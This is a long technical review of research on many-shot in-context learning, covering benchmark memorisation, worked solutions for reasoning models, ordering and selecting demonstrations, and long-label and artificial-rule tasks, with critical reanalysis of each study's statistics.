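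Golchin and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to label the items. It was nearly always more accurate on those it had reproduced. On the three datasets where demonstrations improved accuracy, overall accuracy rose with the share of memorised items, with correlations between 0.88 and 1.00. On RTE, where accuracy fell as demonstrations were added, the correlation was −0.30. Golchin and colleagues argue that memorisation explains much of the benefit of demonstrations on the other three datasets and inflates scores on standard tests.

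The evidence for this is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation comes from only five prompt lengths, and any two quantities that rise with the number of demonstrations will be strongly correlated. Some items are also easy to complete without having seen them before. Given "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful" and a few WNLI items to show the pattern, a capable model could well guess that the second sentence is "Pete is very successful". GPT-4 may therefore have learned from the demonstrations how such items usually end. Testing newly written items in the same style would show how often that happens. The experiment also used only one model and took its items from the datasets' training portions, so it doesn't measure how much any published test score is inflated.

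Greenblatt checked for memorisation by comparing scores on easy and hard problems, since a model should do worse on hard ones unless it remembers the answers. On MATH and on past AIME and AMC competitions (the AMC is the qualifying contest for the AIME), Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without any written reasoning, and its accuracy was unrelated to difficulty. Greenblatt considers this strong evidence that these problems were in its training data, and used more obscure ones for the repetition tests.

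That is also a problem for the paraphrase study, which used MATH500. If its model had also memorised MATH problems, a near copy might have helped it recall the original solution. The gain would then overstate how well the model can transfer a method to a problem it has never seen.

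## Problems that need multi-step reasoning

In 2024, before the first reasoning models appeared, Agarwal and colleagues found that worked solutions raised scores on MATH and GPQA. Later studies have produced conflicting results on whether worked solutions help reasoning models.

### From 16 to 128 worked solutions

Chung and colleagues compared four ordinary models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) with four reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion weights). The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, MATH and DetectiveQA, which gives the model evidence from a detective novel and asks a question that takes several deductions. They removed DetectiveQA test questions about any novel that also appeared in the training data. For comparison, they used short classification tasks, such as classifying bank messages.

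On classification, the ordinary models improved steadily with more demonstrations. On reasoning tasks, their scores fluctuated and often fell, even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The plots exaggerate small changes because Chung and colleagues rescaled each curve to have the same standard deviation. In a repeat with new geometry demonstrations, Qwen2.5-14B's score, averaged over five orders, was nearly flat, at 58.4% with 16 demonstrations and 57.4% with 90. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8%, but its scores varied widely between orders.

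The reasoning models did better, and Chung and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models as improving almost without interruption on mathematics. Their detailed results for Qwen3-14B and for GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, are less tidy:

| Model and task | 16 shots | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
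| Qwen3-14B, DetectiveQA | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2, DetectiveQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

Qwen3-14B's whole gain on geometry came between 64 and 128 demonstrations. Its score also rose by 4.0 to 5.2 points over that range in each of three other orders, so a lucky order can't explain the gain. GPT-5.2 gained nothing on geometry. The DetectiveQA percentages are consistent with a test of 154 questions, so Qwen3-14B's fall from 16 to 128 demonstrations amounts to five questions and GPT-5.2's rise to eight. Either change could be due to chance.

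These results also lack a score with no demonstrations, so accuracy could have dropped between zero and 16 demonstrations and then partly recovered. The scores are low enough to make this plausible. Ministral 3 8B, a smaller model than Qwen3-14B, got 87.5% on MATH500 without demonstrations, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's paper, reports 97.3% for DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is rough because MATH500 mixes all subjects. Exact-match scoring may also have rejected some correct answers, in which case longer prompts might help mainly by showing MATH's answer format.

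### Turning off reasoning and swapping solutions

Qwen3 models can reason before answering or answer directly. With 128 demonstrations, turning reasoning off lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 73.1% to 65.8% on geometry and from 91.3% to 88.1% on number theory, but didn't change its DetectiveQA score. Qwen3-8B lost between 2.6 and 4.8 points on the three tasks. Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that models need their own reasoning to make use of long prompts of worked solutions. But reasoning helps with mathematics even without such prompts. To support their conclusion, they would need to show that turning reasoning off lowers scores more with 128 demonstrations than with 16, but they report only the result with 128.

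Qwen3-14B wrote 24% less reasoning on geometry with 128 demonstrations than with 16. The researchers who reported this suggest that the demonstrations had already taught the model the procedures. It may also have been imitating the brevity of the solutions in the prompt.

A more direct test kept every question and final answer but replaced all the worked solutions with the one from the first demonstration. With 128 demonstrations, 127 had a solution to a different problem.

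| Model | Solutions in the prompt | 16 shots | 128 shots | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct ones | 57.6% | 67.0% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | First one repeated | 57.6% | 65.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct ones | 66.2% | 73.1% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | First one repeated | 67.0% | 70.6% | 3.6 |

Chung and colleagues cite the drops at 128 demonstrations as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures. The scores are consistent with a test on MATH's 479 geometry questions, which would mean that Qwen3-8B got six fewer questions right and Qwen3-14B twelve fewer. In a question-by-question comparison, a net loss of six is statistically significant only if no more than nine questions changed between right and wrong, and a net loss of twelve only if no more than 37 did. Far more than nine probably changed, because these models don't always give the same answer to the same question.

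The gains in the last column are more informative. With the wrong solutions, Qwen3-8B kept 87% of its improvement and Qwen3-14B kept about half. So most of Qwen3-8B's gain from the longer prompt must have come from something the swap didn't change, such as the questions, the final answers or their format.

### Solutions written by the model

Chung and colleagues next had models write their own solutions to the practice problems. For the Qwen3 models, they used the first solution to each problem whether or not it was correct. The table shows results on number theory, averaged over five orders of the examples.

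| Model | Author of the solutions | 16 shots | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Dataset | 86.3% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B | 89.3% | 92.2% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Dataset | 83.5% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.6% | 87.4% | 91.1% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 86.3% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 81.2% |

Both models did better with their own solutions than with the dataset's, as Gemini had in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments. Even solutions with wrong answers helped. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% with 16 geometry demonstrations containing its own wrong solutions, and 23.6% with 16 containing the dataset's correct ones.

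Chung and colleagues explain this by analogy with teaching. A demonstration is useful if the model can follow it, and a model most easily follows its own way of reasoning. The table doesn't support their further claim that stronger models should depend less on their own solutions because they can also follow those written by others. Qwen3-14B gained an average of 3.7 points from using its own solutions, while the weaker Qwen3-8B gained only 1.8. Qwen3-8B also did better with Qwen3-14B's solutions than with its own when given 16 or 32 examples, but much worse when given 128.

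Another explanation is that a model reasons worse when it imitates the style of textbook solutions. This might also account for Gemini's decline on MATH, and it would explain why wrong solutions in the model's own style do so little harm. If it is right, a model should score about as well with its own solutions as with no demonstrations, but checking this also requires the missing zero-shot score.

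### Similar questions that need different methods

For each target item, Chung and colleagues also retrieved demonstrations with the most similar questions and, separately, the least similar. On average across five models, the similar demonstrations gave the best results on the bank messages. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, they did worse than both the dissimilar demonstrations and the original set.

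One of their examples shows why. The target problem has a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at a right angle, and the task is to find the longer of the two pieces it cuts that side into. The longest side is 100, and similar triangles give 80 × 80 / 100 = 64. The retrieved problem also involves finding a length in a diagram of right-angled triangles, but its triangles have angles of 60 degrees, so the solution halves 24 twice to get 6. A model that copies the halving gets the target problem wrong.

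The encoder compared only the questions. Comparing solutions might find problems that need the same method, but the target problem has no solution to compare until the model has attempted it.

### Order sensitivity in long prompts of solutions

On classification tasks, shuffling the demonstrations matters less as prompts get longer. Chung and colleagues report that with worked solutions, it matters more as prompts get longer. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across five orders, in percentage points, when they repeated the experiment with new demonstrations. The last column is for 128 demonstrations with the Qwen3 models and 90 with the others.

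| Model and task | 16 shots | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

Three of the four models ended with a larger spread than they started with, but five orders give only a crude estimate of spread. One standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times another for the difference to be significant, and none of these increases is that large. When the demonstrations contained the models' own solutions, the spread shrank for three of the four. The evidence that order sensitivity grows with worked solutions is therefore weak, and the safest reading is that it doesn't fade as it does with classification.

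### Measuring the smoothness of an order

Chung and colleagues propose that a good order moves gradually from one idea to the next. To measure this, they turn each demonstration, including its solution, into an embedding e. An ordered list of demonstrations is then a path through points, and its curvature is the total of the angles by which the path turns:

θᵢ = arccos[ (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (|eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁| |eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ|) ]

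Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose demonstration A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (2, 1). A path through these three points has only one turn.

| Order | First move | Second move | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 45° |
| B, A, C | (−1, 0) | (2, 1) | 153° |
| A, C, B | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 162° |

The order A, B, C is the smoothest, turning by 45°. Its reverse, C, B, A, is equally smooth, because reversing any path leaves its curvature unchanged. Chung and colleagues compare a smooth order to a textbook that builds from basic to advanced material, but the same material in reverse order would have the same curvature.

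Across random orders of 128 mathematics demonstrations, higher curvature went with lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.63 for the three subjects. Each set was tested in five orders. With only five data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 in magnitude to be significant, so these correlations are meaningful only if they pool results from several models or sets.

They also suggest that longer prompts are more sensitive to order because random orders of many demonstrations contain more sharp turns. But every random order of a long list contains many sharp turns, and the average angle should vary less across orders of 128 demonstrations than across orders of 16.

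#### Finding a smooth order

Nobody can check every order of 128 demonstrations, so the method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a cheap route through them. On the three points, it works like this:

1. It gives each move a cost, which is the distance as a share of the largest distance between any two points, plus an angle as a share of 180°. The angle is the turn the path would make if it went next to the demonstration nearest the midpoint of the move.
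2. Moving from A to B costs 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, from B to C 0.63 + 0.90 = 1.53, and from C back to A 1.00 + 0.85 = 1.85.
3. It finds a cheap round trip, here A to B to C and back to A.
4. It cuts the most expensive move, from C to A, which leaves the order A, B, C.

For longer lists, the program improves the round trip by rearranging parts of it. It tries up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest path. This takes less than a minute.

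Chung and colleagues report an average gain of 3.81% from this method. Across the 24 comparisons with the original order in their main table, the average gain is 1.6 points. The smooth order scored higher in 18 of these comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. The largest gain, 5.4 points, was for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations. With smooth orders, though, GPT-5.2's geometry score was highest with one of the shortest prompts, falling from 81.2% with 16 demonstrations to 76.0% with 128.

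A control experiment gives better evidence that smoothness matters. It kept similar demonstrations close together but made the path turn as sharply as possible. The smooth order beat the jagged one in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 2.7 points. Most of that gap came from the jagged order, which scored 1.7 points below the original order, while the smooth order scored only 1.0 points above it. On number theory, the smooth order did not improve on the original. Avoiding a very bad order may therefore matter more than finding a very good one.

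### Long solutions to harder problems

*DeepSeek-R1*, the paper released with the model, warns that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and advises users to describe the problem and the answer format instead, but it gives no scores for this comparison. R1's training may explain the problem. DeepSeek trained R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, on prompts with a short instruction and a single question, so a list of solved problems would have been unfamiliar.

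The warning doesn't hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. Examples can show a model where the labellers drew the line between two levels, which it can't work out by reasoning alone. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) also argues that in-context learning improves reasoning models and makes them overthink less.

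One possible reason for the trouble with R1 is that most standard demonstrations date from weaker models, and their short solutions might hold a reasoning model back. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this with solutions written by R1 itself. (This is not the Wang who studied noise in evaluations.) For each target item, they retrieved up to three solved problems with the most similar questions from a collection of 114,000. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, with 7 and 32 billion weights. Accuracy fell for all five models on both tests:

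| Test | Drop with one demonstration | Drop with three |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6 to 16 points | up to 35 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 to 5 points | 4 to 8 points |

The smallest of these drops amount to only about two questions. But a 35-point drop amounts to more than ten of the 30 AIME problems, and it is unlikely that all five models did worse by chance.

#### How the demonstrations mislead

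Wang and colleagues split the model's work into two stages. In the notation used earlier, with D for the demonstrations,

p(C′, y′ | x′, D) = p(C′ | x′, D) · p(y′ | x′, C′, D)

The demonstrations can introduce errors into the reasoning C′, the step from reasoning to answer y′, or both. Wang and colleagues describe two ways this happens. A model may copy the steps from a similar problem as if the two problems were the same, or it may fail to adapt a useful method. They illustrate both with individual answers and don't count how often each occurs.

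One of Wang and colleagues' examples of copying is not convincing. The demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The target problem involves eight-digit numbers made from the same digits and divisible by 22, and the model concludes that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both add up to 18. They call this a misapplied shortcut. The model may have reached this step for a bad reason, but it is correct if the number uses each digit once. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. All the digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, and it can't exceed 16, which leaves only zero.

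In one seating problem, the demonstration lists every pair of adjacent seats so that no two people sit next to each other. The target problem allows two people to sit side by side and forbids only three in a row. The model applied the demonstration's rule to the target problem and forbade any two people from sitting next to each other.

#### Removing the demonstrations before the answer

As a simple remedy, Wang and colleagues let the model reason with the demonstration in the prompt, then removed it before the model answered. This worked better than ordinary prompting with one demonstration but worse than prompting with none, so the demonstration must already have damaged some of the reasoning.

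In their full method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), the model first compares the target problem with the solved one, then uses the comparison to extract useful ideas from the worked solution, and finally solves the target problem with those ideas but without the worked solution. A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model checks and corrects its reasoning. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025. In the last two columns, the model solves each problem several times without demonstrations and gives its most common answer.

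| Model | No demonstrations | I2S | I2S+ | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| R1-distilled, 14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 51.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 44.7% |

I2S also raised GPT-4.1's score from 34% to 48%. Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help when the model uses them properly. But I2S and I2S+ both give the model several more chances to think about the problem, which could account for most of the gain. I2S beat a vote among three answers by at most 2.7 points, less than one AIME problem. A vote among 32 answers, which Wang and colleagues consider roughly equal to I2S+ in computation, beat I2S+ for all three models, though on GPQA I2S+ beat the vote for two of them. Running I2S with an unrelated solved problem would show how much the relevant one contributes.

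### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain why one found gains and the other found losses. They differed in at least four other ways:

| | Chung and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 16 demonstrations with up to 128 | None with one to three |
| Length of each solution | About 800 tokens for geometry | About 6,100 tokens for AIME |
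| Choice of demonstrations | One set for all questions | Most similar to each question |
| Problems | MATH, DetectiveQA | AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond |

Both studies may be right about the ranges they measured, since accuracy could fall with the first few demonstrations and recover with dozens more.

Total prompt length alone is unlikely to explain the losses. Three AIME demonstrations take up about 21,000 tokens, as much as 26 geometry demonstrations, and the Qwen3 models were still improving on geometry at roughly 100,000 tokens. A more plausible cause is that the models had too few tokens left for their own reasoning. Wang and colleagues capped the prompt and answer together at about 32,000 tokens, so three AIME demonstrations left around 11,000. On GPQA, where the solutions were shorter, some 22,000 remained and the losses were much smaller. But a single AIME demonstration left about 25,000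 tokens and scores still fell by 6 to 16 points, so the token limit probably isn't the whole explanation.

Retrieval probably contributed too. Chung and colleagues found that similar questions made poor demonstrations for mathematics, and Ministral often answered a demonstration's question instead of the target question. Wang and colleagues used only retrieved demonstrations in this experiment, so their results don't show whether random ones would have done less harm.

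Difficulty could matter because demonstrations can shorten a model's reasoning. Qwen3-14B reasoned 24% less with more geometry demonstrations and still improved, but the same cut might hurt its performance on an AIME problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar divide in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. On MATH-500, longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised their scores. Its developers use no demonstrations for harder problems, because examples can limit how long a model reasons.

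Testing one model on AIME and on MATH geometry, with zero to 128 short, randomly chosen solutions in the prompt, would separate the effect of difficulty from that of most other differences. Repeating the test with solutions retrieved for their similarity to each problem would then measure how much that similarity hurts performance.

### Finding the few demonstrations that matter

Performance can also rise with the number of demonstrations because a larger set is more likely to include a few very good ones. If five examples in a pool of 75 provide most of the benefit, a random 16 will contain about one of them on average, and a random 60 will contain four. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, tested this idea with Gemini 1.5 Pro on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, using the model's own solutions as examples. They ranked the examples much as Li and colleagues ranked robot demonstrations,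 by measuring accuracy with random subsets and estimating each example's contribution. They used a Gaussian process, a more flexible statistical model, instead of a linear regression, and scored each example by how steeply the predicted accuracy rose when it was included.

They then built prompts from the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples. In a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the best examples did almost as well as all 42. In one about recognising geometric shapes, about ten of the best did at least as well as 30 of the worst. Accuracy on the shapes task kept rising as random sets grew, but with the best examples it peaked early and then declined. Rising accuracy with random sets is therefore not a good reason to use every available example.

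After finding a strong subset, Wan and colleagues used it as a prompt for writing better solutions to all the practice problems. Their method, BRIDGE, alternates between choosing a subset and rewriting the solutions. Each selection round tests 32 subsets, and a program uses earlier results to decide which to try next. The table shows Gemini's average accuracy on 16 tasks with 75 practice problems each.

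| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 75 problems with answers only | 74.2% |
| All the model's correct solutions | 79.6% |
| The same, rewritten twice without choosing a subset | 82.4% |
| BRIDGE, one subset chosen, nothing rewritten | 82.1% |
| BRIDGE, two rounds of choosing and rewriting | 87.1% |

After two rounds, rewriting alone reached 82.4%, and choosing subsets added another 4.8 points. About half of BRIDGE's total gain of 7.5 points came from two tasks, tracking shuffled objects and closing brackets in the right order. The same method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average from 88.5% to 92.2%.

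Wan and colleagues usually chose the subsets by testing them on the same practice problems that supplied the demonstrations, so a prompt could contain the question being tested and its answer. This makes the choice of subset less reliable. The final scores come from separate questions, so copying answers from the prompt can't have inflated them.

BRIDGE also compares well with fine-tuning when there is little data. It scored 62.0% on writing database queries, while LoRA fine-tuning scored 58.2% with 256 examples and 63.8% with all 9,428. These experiments used models from 2024 that weren't trained to reason at length. Influential demonstrations might explain why Qwen3-14B's geometry score jumped between 64 and 128 demonstrations, but Chung and colleagues didn't score demonstrations individually.

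### What developers advise

OpenAI's early advice for its o-series reasoning models was to start without examples and add them only as needed, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI also advised against asking these models to "think step by step", because they already do.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide to a 2026 model family, recommends removing repeated instructions and examples. It says developers should keep an example if it expresses a product requirement or corrects a measured weakness. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and reduced the number of tokens by 41% to 66%. OpenAI doesn't report how much of these effects came from removing examples rather than other cuts. The guide advises developers to start with a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at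 a time, and repeat the same tests after each change.

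## Tasks whose rules must be learned from the prompt

A task with one-word answers can still be hard if the model has to work out the rule from the demonstrations. For example, a prompt might list strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled "yes" or "no" depending on whether the number of 0s is even. The model faces the same difficulty when it has to learn 174 labels or translate into a language that was missing from its training text.

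When a model fails at such a task, the prompt may contain too little evidence, so that even an ideal learner would fail. The evidence may be there, but the model may make poor use of long text. Or the model may be unable to carry out the rule even when it has the rule in front of it. Experimenters can try to tell these explanations apart by changing the prompt:

| Explanation | Change to the prompt | Result if the explanation is right |
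|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | Add new demonstrations | Accuracy rises |
| Poor use of long text | Keep only the useful part | Accuracy rises |
| Unable to carry out the rule | State the rule | Accuracy stays low |

### Up to 174 labels

*LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on six datasets with 28 to 174 labels. Each prompt included one to five examples of every label. In Discovery, the hardest dataset, the model is given two sentences and picks the linking word or phrase, such as "however", from 174 options. In DialogRE, it is given dialogue from the television series *Friends* and names the relationship between two people or things.

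The table shows scores with one and five demonstrations per label. The DialogRE scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and the others are accuracy.

| Model | Bank messages, 77 labels | DialogRE, 36 labels | Discovery, 174 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.5 → 84.4 | 42.9 → 57.7 | 1.5 → 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 → 71.4 | 40.6 → 45.3 | 2.8 → 0.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.0 → 26.0 | 16.8 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
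| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.8 → 70.4 | 29.6 → 34.3 | 14.0 → 2.8 |
| Best specialised model | 94.4 | 77.1 | 87.4 |

Random guessing on Discovery would score about 0.6%, so with five demonstrations per label, three of these four models did no better than chance. The specialised model scored 87.4%, so the task is learnable, but Discovery has at least 10,000 training examples per label. Many linking words fit the same pair of sentences, and five examples of each may not be enough to show how they differ.

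Gemini's score fell from 14.0% to 2.8% as the prompts grew from 10,000 to 50,000 tokens. The longer prompts contained more evidence, so too little evidence can't explain the drop, which suggests that Gemini uses long text poorly. On TacRED, a dataset with 41 labels, grouping the demonstrations by label lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 20.3 points and Gemini's by 22.3. Bertsch and colleagues found a similar drop with Llama 2.

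Several small open models scored zero, even on the bank messages. Random guessing among the 77 topics would get six or seven of the 500 test messages right, so these models were probably not producing usable answers. Their zeros on Discovery are therefore poor evidence of how hard its 174 labels are to learn.

### Similar demonstrations or all of them

Models released later in 2024 could make use of longer prompts, at least on easier datasets. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested 12 models with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. They wanted to know which tasks a model can do by finding a few similar demonstrations, and which require it to learn from the whole set. For each target item, they removed either the most similar tenth of the demonstrations or the least similar tenth, and calculated

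ratio = score without the least similar / score without the most similar

averaged over seven prompt lengths. If a model scores 80 without the least similar demonstrations and 64 without the most similar, the ratio is 1.25, which means that it depends on close matches. Classification tasks had high ratios, as did the task of recognising geometric shapes. Mathematics, summarisation and most other reasoning tasks had ratios near 1.

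Zou and colleagues built the benchmark ManyICLBench from five tasks with high ratios ("similar-sample" tasks) and 11 with low ratios ("all-sample" tasks). The table shows average scores by prompt length.

| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | Similar-sample | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | All-sample | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
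| Llama 3.1 70B | Similar-sample | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All-sample | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large | Similar-sample | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Large | All-sample | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | Similar-sample | 31.6 | 63.6 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | All-sample | 40.5 | 40.7 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

On similar-sample tasks, every model improved up to 16,000 tokens, and most declines began after 32,000 or 64,000. On all-sample tasks, many models struggled from 16,000 tokens, and some from as few as 2,000.

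The name "all-sample" is misleading, however. A ratio near 1 means that removing similar demonstrations does no more harm than removing dissimilar ones. That would happen if the model learned from all of them, but also if it learned from none. The scores suggest that the models learned little on all-sample tasks. Going from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens raised Qwen2-72B's score by 3 points on these tasks, compared with 37 on similar-sample tasks. Zou and colleagues also found that on some all-sample tasks, new demonstrations brought no significant benefit over repeated ones.

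The evidence for the similar-sample group is stronger. On the bank messages and a dataset with about 150 labels, using only the most similar tenth of the demonstrations worked nearly as well as using the full set once prompts were long. Leaving out that tenth hurt performance at every prompt length. The pattern was the same when the removed demonstrations were replaced with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so missing labels weren't the cause.

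A long prompt can damage skills unrelated to learning a rule. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B's performance on mathematics problems collapsed, and it got stuck repeating itself. In one problem it needed the number of ways to choose two things from nine, which is 36. It got this right with shorter prompts but wrote 42 with the longest one. Accuracy also began to fall at shorter prompt lengths on hard problems than on easy ones. Zou and colleagues suspect that Llama had too little training on very long text, since its long training examples averaged about 38,000 tokens. Qwen2-72B had no such collapse, so prompt length alone doesn't cause it.

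### Nine tasks with artificial symbols

It is hard to tell how much of a rule a model already knew when a task uses ordinary text, so de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, used strings, mazes and graphs made of artificial symbols. The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with up to 100 demonstrations in the prompt. Eight tasks had yes-or-no answers with equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%. De Wynter deliberately mislabeled 5% of the items, so a perfect learner would score 95%.

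The table gives the highest average accuracy the models reached with any type of prompt, and the accuracy of a conventional learning program such as a decision tree. The averages for stack, reversal and Hamiltonian path leave out some models that ran out of tokens.

| Task | Question | Best average | Demonstrations | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 50 | 87% |
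| Hamiltonian path | Does the path visit every point once? | 89% | 100 | – |
| Vending machine, check | Is the stated balance right? | 81% | 10 | 84% |
| Parity | Is the number of 0s even? | 80% | 100 | 95% |
| Maze, complete | Do the moves join two parts of a path? | 77% | 100 | – |
| Stack | Do the operations produce this string? | 73% | 50 | 72% |
| Maze, solve | Do the moves lead to the exit? | 63% | 50 | – |
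| Reversal | Is one half the other half backwards? | 61% | 100 | 72% |
| Vending machine, total | What is the balance? | 16% | 5 | – |

The models could score very differently on similar tasks. A finite-state machine, which reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed set of states it is in, can do both pattern matching and maze solving, yet the models' scores on the two differed by 31 points. Conventional programs beat the models' average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tried them, but they had 2,000 training examples, 20 times as many as the longest prompt contained.

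#### The number and mix of demonstrations

Accuracy generally rose with more demonstrations, and seven of the nine best averages came at 50 or 100. De Wynter argues that this contradicts the common view that a few examples are enough. Some of the rise came from the models learning how to format their answers. With two demonstrations and no instructions, they averaged 16% on parity, far below chance, because the scoring program counted unreadable answers as wrong. Accuracy on maze completion rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with 100 in prompts without instructions.

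Instructions mattered less as prompts included more demonstrations. When De Wynter replaced the task description with random words, accuracy started low but eventually came close to that of prompts with real descriptions. Random words in the worked steps of the demonstrations lowered accuracy much more, to an average of 23%.

In further tests with GPT-4o, shuffling the demonstrations made little difference. Using only demonstrations with the answer "no" gave average accuracy at least as high as the usual mix, though accuracy varied more. De Wynter takes this as evidence that the proportion of labels hardly matters when there are many demonstrations. But most of the prompts also described the task, so the model may have got the rule from the description.

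Drawing new demonstrations at random for the prompts gave lower accuracy than keeping one fixed set. De Wynter concludes that models learn the particular distribution they observe. The fixed set might also just have been a good one, and testing several fixed sets would show whether it was.

#### Test items unlike the demonstrations

A learner that has found the rule should be able to apply it to unfamiliar items. De Wynter generated the items with small random processes. Changing the probabilities in these processes by up to 0.85 produced four more test sets that followed the same rule but were less and less like the demonstrations. In the maze tasks, for example, the mazes could be a different size.

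Average accuracy fell as the test sets became less familiar, for every kind of prompt with meaningful text. De Wynter reports the slopes of fitted lines, apparently in points per test set. If that is the unit, accuracy fell by about 2 points from the most familiar set to the least familiar when prompts had only demonstrations, and by about 6 when they used a chain of thought. GPT-4o with a chain of thought lost about 11 points.

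De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not robust learning. The figures support this mainly for chains of thought. The paper also calls automatically optimised prompts brittle, but their average slope was the same as for ordinary descriptions. A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned a general rule, because a model that barely beats guessing has little accuracy to lose.

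### Prompting and fine-tuning on invented languages

If a model can't learn a rule from examples in its prompt, fine-tuning it on the same examples can show whether they contained enough information. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The examples were strings from invented languages, with no instructions.

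Each language has a grammar that builds strings from smaller pieces. In one of them, A10 can be "3 1" or "1 2 3", A11 can be "6 5" or "6 4 5", and A12 can be "8 7" or "9 8 7". A larger piece, A14, is either A11 followed by A10 and A12, or A10 followed by A11 and A12. So "6 5 3 1 8 7" is a valid A14, but changing the last digit to 8 makes it invalid. A full string combines many such pieces.

To test a model, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether it gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This works better than comparing the probabilities of valid strings alone, because strings that are nearly right also become more probable.

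After fine-tuning on 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning also did better for most models when both methods used the same number of strings, though prompting came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than the older Llama 2 7B.

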